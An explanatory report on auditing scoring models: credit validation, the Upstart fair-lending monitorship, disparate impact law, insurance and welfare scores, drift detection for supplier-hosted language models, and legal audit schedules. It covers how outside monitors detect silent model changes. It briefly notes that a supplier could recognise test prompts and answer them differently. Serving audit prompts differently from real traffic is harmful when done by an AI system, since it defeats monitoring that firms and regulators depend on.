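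The second part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. Validators check both calibration and ranking, because a score can be well calibrated and still rank borrowers badly. A common measure of ranking is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, or KS. For each possible cut-off, the validator takes the percentage of defaulters who scored below it and subtracts the percentage of good payers who did. KS is the largest difference. If 70 percent of defaulters and 30 percent of good payers scored below 620, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference, KS is 40 points. Validators calculate it on loans that the developers did not use to build the model, preferably from a later period.

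The third part is ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the score still works as products, customers and markets change.

SR 26-2 sets no timetable for any of this. The right frequency depends on the model's importance, how often it changes and how quickly new data arrive. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already told small banks that they did not have to validate their models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 is also not enforceable in itself. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

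The guidance covers machine learning that predicts default but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are new and changing fast. Banks are supposed to control these systems through their general risk management. The OCC has said the regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

An auditor will therefore struggle to show that a bank has deviated from SR 26-2 by validating a score too rarely. The bank's own policy is a better standard. If the policy requires a validation every year and the last one was two years ago, the bank has clearly deviated from it.

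### The population stability index

Lenders can monitor the mix of scores without waiting for defaults. The usual measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of cases in a score band, usually its share when the lender built the model, and a is the actual share now. The lender calculates the term for each band and adds them up. Suppose half of all applicants used to fall in a high-risk band and half in a low-risk one, and the split is now 60/40:

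(0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6/0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.041 (after rounding)

Lenders commonly treat 0.1 as the first warning line, so this shift would not trigger a warning. The split would have to reach about 66/34 to trigger one. But in a sample of 10,000 applicants, chance would rarely move either share by more than 1 percentage point, and a move of 10 points is 20 standard deviations, so the change is certainly real. It may also matter, because if 10 percent of the high-risk band and 2 percent of the low-risk band default, the expected default rate among all applicants has risen from 6 to 6.8 percent.

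In small samples, the index has the opposite problem: it can exceed the warning line of 0.1 when nothing has changed. With a fixed reference and no real change, its average value is roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of cases. For ten bands and 50 cases, that is 9/50, or 0.18. This helps explain the constant false alarms in Singh's simulation of small daily batches. Auditors should therefore treat 0.1 as a rule of thumb for the size of a change, not as a statistical test, and use it only when the sample is large enough to measure that size.

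The index also measures only who is applying, not whether their scores are accurate. If a recession doubles the default rate in every score band but the mix of applicants stays the same, the index stays near zero.

### Waiting for defaults

Outcome delay, the wait between a decision and the event that shows whether it was right, limits what frequent audits can achieve. Suppose a lender judges each loan by whether the borrower defaults within 12 months, and a fault enters the score in January. The lender will not have full results for January's loans until the following January. If the first audit after that finds the fault, it will have gone undetected for an average of 12 months plus half the audit interval.

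| Audit interval | Average detection delay |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 18 months |
| 3 months | 13.5 months |
| 1 month | 12.5 months |
| 1 day | 12 months |

Moving from annual to quarterly audits saves 4.5 months, but moving from monthly to daily ones saves only about two weeks.

An earlier sign of trouble would help more. If the auditor counts borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months, monthly audits have an average delay of 3.5 months. But early missed payments are rarer than defaults over a year, so the auditor needs more loans. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 4 to 6 percent takes about 1,860 loans from each period, while detecting the same proportional rise from 1 to 1.5 percent takes about 7,750. Early missed payments may also have different causes from later defaults, so an auditor should treat them as a reason to investigate rather than a substitute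 for the full results.

### The applicants a lender refused

A lender cannot find out by waiting whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a report by the law firm Relman Colfax on an online lending platform, points out that this can carry an error from one model to the next. If an old model wrongly rated some good payers as risky, the lender refused them and has no record of how they would have repaid. The mistake therefore does not show up in the lender's records, and a new model trained on them can repeat it.

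Suppose a lender refuses 400 of every 1,000 applicants because its model predicts that 30 percent of those 400 would default. If the true figure is 15 percent, the lender is turning away 340 people who would have repaid, rather than the 280 it expects. Its validation reports could still show no error, because they cover only the 600 people it approved.

The most direct remedy is an experiment in which the lender approves a random 200 of the applicants it would normally refuse. The model predicts 60 defaults among them, so a result of about 30 would be far too low to be chance. The experiment costs money, and some borrowers will be worse off because they took loans they could not repay. A cheaper option is to look up how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, but people who found a loan elsewhere were probably better risks than those who did not.

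### How a fair-lending audit works

Fair-lending audits check whether a lender unlawfully discriminates against groups such as women or Black applicants. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification.

The auditor first needs to know who belongs to which group. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either Black or white. Of the people with an applicant's surname, 40 percent are Black, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its relative likelihood of living there gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and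 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6), or 67 percent.

Errors in estimates of applicants' race can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If a fifth of the people the auditor classes as Black are white, and a twentieth of those classed as white are Black, the measured approval rates are 59.25 percent for white applicants and 48 percent for Black applicants. The measured ratio is then 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. This assumes the errors are unrelated to creditworthiness. In practice, neighbourhood is related to both race and credit, so the errors can make the disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

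The auditor then measures the disparity. Relman Colfax used the impact ratio for approvals and the standardised mean difference for interest rates, which is the difference between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of all rates. If Black borrowers pay 22 percent on average, white borrowers pay 20 percent and the standard deviation is 8 points, the result is 0.25. The firm investigated further if a disparity was statistically significant and large enough to matter, which it defined as an impact ratio below 0.90 or a standardised difference above 0.30.

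It did not first adjust for income or credit history. Adjusting for them would assume that the lender uses them in the best available way, which the next step tests. Skipping the adjustment may seem unfair to lenders, since groups can differ in their average risk of default.

In that step, the auditor looks for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that meets the lender's legitimate needs with a smaller disparity. Software builds many versions of the model by leaving out different combinations of inputs and changing its training settings. The auditor then compares their accuracy and disparities. Relman Colfax would reject an alternative that helped one group by creating a substantial new disparity for another or predicting another group's risk much less accurately.

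### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's model approves and prices loans for partner banks and investors, using education as well as ordinary credit data. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, raised concerns that using education data could disadvantage borrowers of colour. That December, the two groups and Upstart appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, which published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

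Upstart had already switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It adjusted the incomes so that the average for colleges where one racial minority predominated equaled the average for the rest. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, had separately required Upstart to report significant model changes before making them and to test the model periodically for adverse impact.

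The monitor found no evidence that any single input was acting as a stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. Its method could not examine combinations of inputs that the model created internally, so the finding does not rule out stand-ins among those combinations.

The audit did find a disparity in approvals. In early 2021, the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Women were approved at a lower rate than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Hispanic applicants were approved at a higher rate than white applicants. A year later, Upstart's figures showed that the ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90 and that Hispanic applicants were now approved at a lower rate than white applicants, though their ratio was not below 0.90. Anyone still relying on the 2021 audit would have been wrong about the direction of the disparity for Hispanic applicants.

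The monitor's search produced two alternatives of particular interest, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with Upstart's original model. The error measure combines errors in predicting default and in predicting early repayment, which also reduces investors' income.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
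| Applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that the original model's predictions were exact, which the monitor knew to be false. They also leave out people who would have repaid but whom the original model refused. Model 2 predicted default as accurately as the original. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer good payers.

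The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the same method to later versions. An audit that takes longer than the life of a model can improve the firm's procedures but can't correct the decisions the model is making.

### How much accuracy is a smaller disparity worth?

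According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and improvements to the disparate impact tests it ran before every model update. But Upstart and Relman Colfax never agreed on when an alternative model is accurate enough.

The monitor and Upstart both measured accuracy by splitting borrowers' records into parts, training a model on all but one part and testing it on the part left out. They repeated this for each part. The monitor calculated the standard error of the original model's average error, which estimates how much that average would vary by chance. It accepted an alternative model if its average error was within one standard error of the original's. With five parts, this margin was 10 points. Upstart instead compared the two models on each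 part and checked whether one was consistently better than the other.

An example shows why the methods disagree. Suppose the original model's errors on five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and the alternative is exactly 5 points worse on each. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is definitely worse. The monitor would calculate a standard error of about 7 points and accept the alternative, because the original model's own average could easily have been 5 points higher.

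Upstart's method is better for detecting whether two models differ, because it removes the variation that affects both. But a real difference can be too small to matter. The monitor argued that this was likely here, and tested the idea by training simpler models on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five parts. This evidence is encouraging but weak, partly because the monitor had chosen the alternative's inputs using data that included the 2019 loans.

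The monitor's threshold also has a weakness, which is that more testing would make it stricter even if nothing about Upstart's business had changed. Using 15 parts instead of five would shrink it from 10 points to about 5, though the monitor considered that too narrow because the results were not independent. It would be better to agree on an acceptable loss of accuracy beforehand, as the monitor says some lenders already do. For example, a lender that tolerates a 5 percent fall in KS before rebuilding a model might accept the same fall in exchange for a smaller disparity.

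Upstart replied that it could not accept such losses, because its partners supply the money and are very sensitive to accuracy. According to a joint announcement on Upstart's website, the company proposed its own alternative, which it claimed could substantially reduce approval disparities. The monitor did not validate the claim.

The monitor's strongest point was that a lender that refuses any loss in performance could run an elaborate search for alternative models before every update and hardly ever adopt one. Developers choose the original model because it scores best on a particular measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse on that measure.

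### Is disparate impact still illegal in US lending?

The monitor based its method on a legal standard that has since changed. Regulation B sets out how lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of credit. From 1977, the regulation recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. In April 2026, the CFPB removed the test and added a statement that the Act does not provide for it (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The change took effect on July 21, 2026.

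Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. Housing groups and two companies, one of which, BLDS, had worked on the Upstart monitorship, sued in Washington in May. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second suit, filed in Massachusetts on October 29.

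The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under that law in 2015. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, has proposed removing its disparate impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts. Removing them would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, lists Illinois and New Jersey among the states that have preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability, and notes that New York has reminded lenders that its fair lending law still applies.

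| Law | Lending covered | Disparate impact in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | Excluded by the regulation now in force; two lawsuits pending |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other housing loans | Recognised by the Supreme Court; HUD has proposed dropping its regulations |
| State law | Varies | Still prohibited in some states, including New York |

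The main legal dispute is over what Congress meant in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The old regulation relied on the Act's legislative history. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims, and says the Supreme Court may well reject them. On policy, HUD argues that the threat of liability pushes organisations to consider race when making decisions, and even to balance results by race, which is itself discrimination. Supporters of the old rule reply that discrimination persists, sometimes disguised in products that use AI, and that a test of intent will miss much of it.

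An impact ratio of 0.75 could be evidence of a violation by a mortgage lender or a lender in New York, but not for a car loan under the federal rule. The auditor therefore has to state which law they are applying and when the decisions were made. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring in April 2026, which the Upstart monitor had cited in support of replacing an input with one that predicts nearly as well but causes less disparity.

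Intentional discrimination remains illegal under federal law, so auditors still need to check for inputs that stand in for race or sex. Lenders also have a commercial reason to keep looking for alternatives, because the search can reveal good customers they are turning away.

### Testing insurers

Life insurers wait much longer than lenders to see outcomes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 policyholders of a certain age dies each year. To detect a 10 percent difference in death rates between two groups, an auditor would need to follow about 1.6 million policyholders in each group for a year, according to the sample-size formula. Insurance audits therefore concentrate on who gets a policy and at what price.

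A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and certain other characteristics. The first detailed rules under the law took effect in 2023 and covered governance and reporting for life insurers. The state extended them to car and health insurers in 2025.

Colorado's insurance regulator also published a draft rule in 2023 that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums across racial groups. If approval rates showed a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points, insurers would have to run further tests to find which data were responsible.

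This threshold can give a different result from the impact ratio that the Upstart monitor used, because a gap in points is stricter when most applicants are approved and a ratio is stricter when few are. If an insurer approves 90 percent of one group and 85 percent of another, the gap reaches 5 points, but the ratio is 0.94, which is well within the acceptable range. If it approves 20 and 16 percent, the gap is only 4 points, but the ratio is 0.80.

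State regulators have also worked through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners on a common tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems, which a group of states arranged to pilot in 2026. Insurers use it to report how much they use AI, how they govern it, how their high-risk systems work and what data those systems use. Their answers should help examiners decide where to look, but examiners still have to test the systems' decisions because the answers are self-reported.

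### A medical score that predicted the wrong outcome

Comparing predictions with outcomes is useful only if the outcome is the right one. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Science* in 2019, in an audit of a commercial score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital with the patients' later costs and health.

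The score predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an ordinary outcomes analysis would have shown little wrong. But hospitals used it to identify the sickest patients, and Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Selecting patients by health instead of cost would have raised the share of automatically chosen patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

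The researchers then worked with the developer on a score that predicted health as well as costs, which reduced the disparity by 84 percent. Recalibrating the original score every week would not have helped, because it already predicted costs accurately. Auditors therefore have to establish a score's purpose before they check its predictions.

### A risk score for student grants

The Dutch agency DUO pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023, it decided whose living arrangements to check partly by using a risk score based on a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. The 2025 audit of this system covered more than 250,000 students.

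DUO did not hold data on students' ethnic origin, so the auditors used software that groups similar students and looks for groups with unusually high scores. The results pointed to disparities between students of Dutch origin and those with a non-European migration background, which were already known from national statistics. The three inputs look neutral, but in combination they were related to origin.

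This method can find groups that nobody thought to test, but also patterns that are due to chance. The auditor should search for groups in one part of the data and test them in another, correcting for the number of groups tested. Someone who knows the system also has to decide what each group means, since a high score for students who live near their parents could simply reflect the agency's rule.

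Like a lender, the agency had missing outcomes. If investigators visit mainly high-scoring students, they will find most of the fraud there, even if it is equally common among other students. Visiting a random sample of all students would show whether the score found fraud any better than chance.

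## What happens to an audit when a supplier controls the model?

Unlike a lender that builds its own credit score, a firm that builds on another company's large language model does not decide when the model changes. The firm's software sends each case to the supplier's servers with the name of a model, such as GPT-4.1, and gets an answer back. The supplier trains, runs and eventually retires the model, but the firm is still responsible for the decision. US banks have little specific guidance on this, because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

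*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes two ways a supplier can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the supplier keeps the same model but serves it differently, for example by changing the hardware, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the supplier serves a different model under the same name, or withdraws the model so that the firm has to move to a successor. In October 2026, for example, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither a redirect like this nor version drift changes the firm's own code, so a firm that audits only after changing its own system would miss both.

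A well-known early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent, and presents this as a change without a new version. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two versions were openly different. The result therefore shows how much an update can change a model, but not that a supplier changed one secretly.

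### The same fairness audit a year later

Facchini wanted to know how long a fairness audit of such a model stays accurate. Each model took the role of a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning tool, and decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. Each of the 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins. Half the founders had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half at a less prestigious university in each of those countries. Each model assessed all 216 founders 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

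Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 calls in total. Facchini chose the preference for elite graduates because it was large and common enough to track, and does not claim that it is unfair.

The first audit covered four models. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 name, and Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts.

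GPT-4.1 still favoured elite graduates in 2026, but by less than in 2025. The average amount by which its offers to them exceeded its offers to others fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and the standardised difference fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. An advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for founders with French names over white Americans disappeared.

A joint test of the audit's nine effects found that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but no single change was statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the small number of names. That analysis could reliably detect a change in the elite effect only if it was at least 0.18, and the measured change was 0.10.

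When Facchini tested GPT-4.1 again five weeks later, the elite effect was 0.38, almost the same as in September. This suggests that the difference between 2025 and 2026 was more than ordinary variation, but one repeat is not enough to measure it. Each GPT-4.1 test also took place on a single day, so a temporary fault in September 2025 would look the same as a lasting change.

Facchini could not identify the cause. OpenAI might have served the same model differently or replaced it, and the 2025 records omit the model name the server returned. The study covers only one task, and only one model could be retested under the same name a year later. Facchini also finalised the hypotheses about change after collecting the first two waves of data, and describes the results as a check on whether the data fit the theory.

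### What the successors did

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with a newer model from the same supplier. The table shows how much each model favoured elite graduates, with refusals counted as zero euros.

| Supplier | Gap in euros, old and new model | Standardised difference, old and new model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966; 24,987 | 0.37; 0.34 |
| Google | 32,141; 21,051 | 0.42; 0.41 |
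| DeepSeek | 31,421; 75,055 | 0.24; 0.77 |
| Mistral | 24,084; 19,691 | 0.23; 0.51 |

Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day, but tested the models in each of the other three pairs a year apart. The overall pattern of effects differed within all four pairs. For the elite effect alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Mistral's gap shrank in euros, but its standardised difference more than doubled because the new model's offers varied much less. An auditor who chose between the two measures after seeing the results could report either an improvement or a deterioration.

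DeepSeek's old model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its new model funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who measured only those amounts would have reported a large improvement.

These results imply funding rates of 62.3 and 55.5 percent for the old DeepSeek model, an impact ratio of 0.89. For the new model, the rates were 90.7 and 57.2 percent, a ratio of 0.63. If the four-fifths rule applied to universities, only the old model would have passed.

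Results could also change within five weeks. Between September and October 2026, the gap for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 grew from about €36,700 to about €71,100, although the model's name and settings stayed the same. The standardised difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had varied almost as much within the September test, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. The elite effect did not change significantly for the other three models tested twice under the same name.

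### How much warning suppliers give

Facchini also read the suppliers' public documents and contracts in October 2026. The table compares the minimum notice the suppliers promised for ordinary models with what they did.

| Supplier | Notice promised before retirement | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
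| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date found for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still active |

Facchini could compare promised and actual notice for two suppliers, and both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the public contracts guaranteed a stable model or a notice period before changes, although a large customer might negotiate better terms.

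These periods cover a model's retirement, which has a set date. But according to OpenAI's documentation, the company also changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. Facchini found no document showing whether such a change affected GPT-4.1 between the two audits.

### Faults that suppliers miss

Even the supplier may not notice version drift. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that reduced the quality of its models' answers in August and September 2025. From August 5, one fault sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4.

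Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. User complaints prompted the investigation, much as outside inquiries exposed Betterment's coding errors. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The company has since promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

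A customer would have struggled to detect this fault. If a firm sent 300 independent test cases while the fault affected 0.8 percent of requests, it would have a 91 percent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. But it would expect only two or three affected answers, which it could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Follow-up requests also tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some users got much worse service than average.

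Keeping the same model version does not protect a firm that buys a finished product, because the supplier can change the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to the company's programming tool, including a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. None affected customers who called the models directly. Internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, but a broader evaluation later found that an instruction to write shorter answers had reduced performance by 3 percent.

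### Detecting silent changes from outside

Customers can look for changes to a model without the supplier's help. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x", requested one token, and compared the average log probabilities in two batches of replies. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the replies between the batches many times and count how often the shuffled batches differ at least as much as the real ones.

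They tracked 189 endpoints, each one model from one supplier, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which is some evidence that OpenAI does not constantly alter its models. But the tracking was in 2025, so it cannot rule out a change to GPT-4.1 in 2026. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The main limitation is that only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers, returned log probabilities.

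*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting model changes from ordinary replies alone. With the randomness setting at zero, a model should always choose the most likely token. But if two tokens are almost tied, small variations in the calculation can make the reply alternate between them, and even a slight change to the model can break the tie.

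The auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps five whose replies vary. They send each of these 50 times to record the usual mix of replies, then three times a day. If the mix changes for several days in a row, the model or the way the supplier runs it has probably changed. When a prompt has two equally likely replies, all three daily replies will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen with all five prompts on the same day only about once in 1,000 days.

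The researchers found persistent changes at 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint a year, though the researchers chose inexpensive endpoints.

Neither method shows what changed or whether it affected anyone. A new type of processor might trigger an alarm without changing any loan decisions. A supplier could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. A firm that buys access through a reseller may also be getting a different model from the official one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found resellers whose output differed statistically from the official model's, and notes that passing such a test does not certify that a reseller is honest.

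### Changes that come and go

Testing decisions directly is slower, but it shows whether a change matters. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days. Most judgments were stable, but three changes in the services shifted judgments while leaving little or no sign on the screen.

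One episode affected Claude Opus 5 on five days in a single week. The model normally gave a neutral score of zero to at most 2.5 percent of presidential actions. On those days the share rose to 8 percent at one effort setting and 14 percent at another, then returned to normal. Monthly audits would probably have missed this, and an audit on one of those days would have captured behaviour that users rarely saw. These were consumer chatbots judging politics, so such episodes may be more or less common with a fixed model version making business decisions.

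The behavior of a fixed model version can change too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026. The measured effect of option order on its answers roughly halved, while the measured effect of wording stayed exactly the same, so an auditor who tracked only wording would have seen no change. The drop in the order effect comes from only 11 groups of matched cases, so its size is uncertain. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of a named version, but it can still change the routing, safety filters and sampling around the model.

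### What a firm can do

The firm should first fix the model version. Suppliers often offer both a general name, which moves to newer models over time, and a dated name for one version. The firm should use the dated name and set the randomness, reasoning effort and other options itself, because defaults can change. This prevents many updates from reaching its customers unannounced, but the supplier can still change its servers, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that ordinary variation remains.

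Its decision log should also record the settings, the model name it requested, and the name and any version code the supplier returned. Facchini's 2025 records lacked the returned name, which made the later comparison harder to interpret. However, the returned name does not prove that the model stayed the same, since Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while that name did not.

Next, the firm should run the same test cases every day. Many should be close to the line between approval and refusal, where a small change is most likely to alter the decision, and some should be paired tests for sex and other protected attributes. The wording and order must stay the same. Vasilyev changed the order of the questions each day, which probably explains why answers differed more between consecutive days than within one day. Constant prompts can expose large changes. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026)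 reran identical prompts and found that one Gemini model's results had shifted by 29 percentage points.

The firm should run the test set many times at the start to learn how much the answers normally vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that repeated runs of the same version gave different answers in 2.8 percent of cases for one model and 7.0 percent for the other. Suppose a firm runs 200 test cases a day, and six of them (3 percent) normally differ from the recorded answer. If it investigates whenever at least 15 differ, it can expect a false alarm about once every two and a half years. A change that raised the rate to 13 percent would almost certainly trigger an alarm on the first day. A change that raised it to 5 percent would take about two weeks on average to detect, so the firm should also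 use a cumulative-sum chart or a sequential test to find small changes sooner.

Finally, the firm should repeat the fairness audit after any sign of change, such as a retirement notice, a redirect, a new version code or an alarm from the daily tests. The computing can be quick, as one of Facchini's 5,400-call tests of Claude took just over an hour. Interpreting the results and fixing problems will take longer, so the firm should audit a successor before switching to it. This may be feasible with three months' notice but not with three days'. A firm that depends on a supplier with short notice periods needs a second model that it has already audited.

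It could also run a model with public weights on its own servers and decide when to update it. If another company runs the model, that company can change it even though the weights are public, as the 34 suspected changes to such models suggest.

### Auditing families of models

Facchini suggests that auditors could test a whole class of models, including each supplier's successive versions, because a bias may outlast the model in which an auditor found it. The elite effect supports this, since it was positive in all 16 tests of the original pitch, across five suppliers. In October 2026, Facchini tried six pitches from different industries on six models, and the effect was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

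However, Facchini chose the elite effect partly because all the models shared it, so its persistence is weak evidence that other biases persist. The advantage for French names, for example, disappeared from GPT-4.1 within a year. The size of the elite effect also ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the 16 tests. Even for a single model, the size usually depended on the pitch. Among the five models that always showed the effect, it was up to 2.7 times as large for one pitch as for another.

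An audit of a model family is therefore most useful for deciding what to test in the next model. An auditor who had seen the elite effect in several DeepSeek models would know to look for it in a new one, in both the funding decisions and the amounts. But most rules limit the size of a gap, and the gap measured in DeepSeek's old model would have been a poor estimate of the gap in its successor. To check compliance with such a limit, the auditor has to test the version making the decisions.

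## What audit schedules do laws and courts impose, and are they followed?

Legislators have mostly scheduled audits by date rather than by model version. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) lets an employer use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law does not require a new audit when the model is updated. If a supplier replaces the model a month after the audit, the employer could argue that the audit remains valid for another eleven months.

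The EU's Digital Services Act also requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. A 2017 EU regulation on algorithmic trading, in which software places orders on financial markets, requires investment firms to assess and validate their own trading systems every year. Each firm's risk managers write the validation report, and its internal auditors, if it has any, check it.

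The EU's AI Act does not require annual audits. For high-risk systems, which include most of those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, Article 72 requires the provider to collect performance data throughout the system's life. Liu points out that the Act does not specify what should trigger a review. Under Article 43, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. Most providers of hiring and credit systems can do this assessment themselves. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so a system that keeps learning can change a lot without a new assessment.

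These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Colorado's 2024 act required firms to assess a high-risk system's impact when they deployed it, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Liu notes that a law signed in May 2026 replaces the act from January 1, 2027 and drops the assessments. The new law relies on notice, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. These can help applicants challenge their own rejections, but an applicant who knows only their own result cannot detect a gap between groups.

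| Law | Interval | Extra trigger | Who does the check | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Within a year before use | None | Independent auditor | Summary on the employer's website |
| EU Digital Services Act | At least yearly | None | Independent auditor | Yes, except confidential parts |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yearly | None, but firms must test major updates | The firm itself | No |
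| EU AI Act, monitoring | Throughout the system's life | None specified for a review | Provider | No |
| EU AI Act, conformity assessment | Once, before sale or use | Substantial modification | Usually the provider, for hiring and credit | No, only a registration entry |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Yearly | Deployment; substantial modification | The firm using the system, or a contractor | No |
| Colorado, 2026 act | None | None | Nobody | No |

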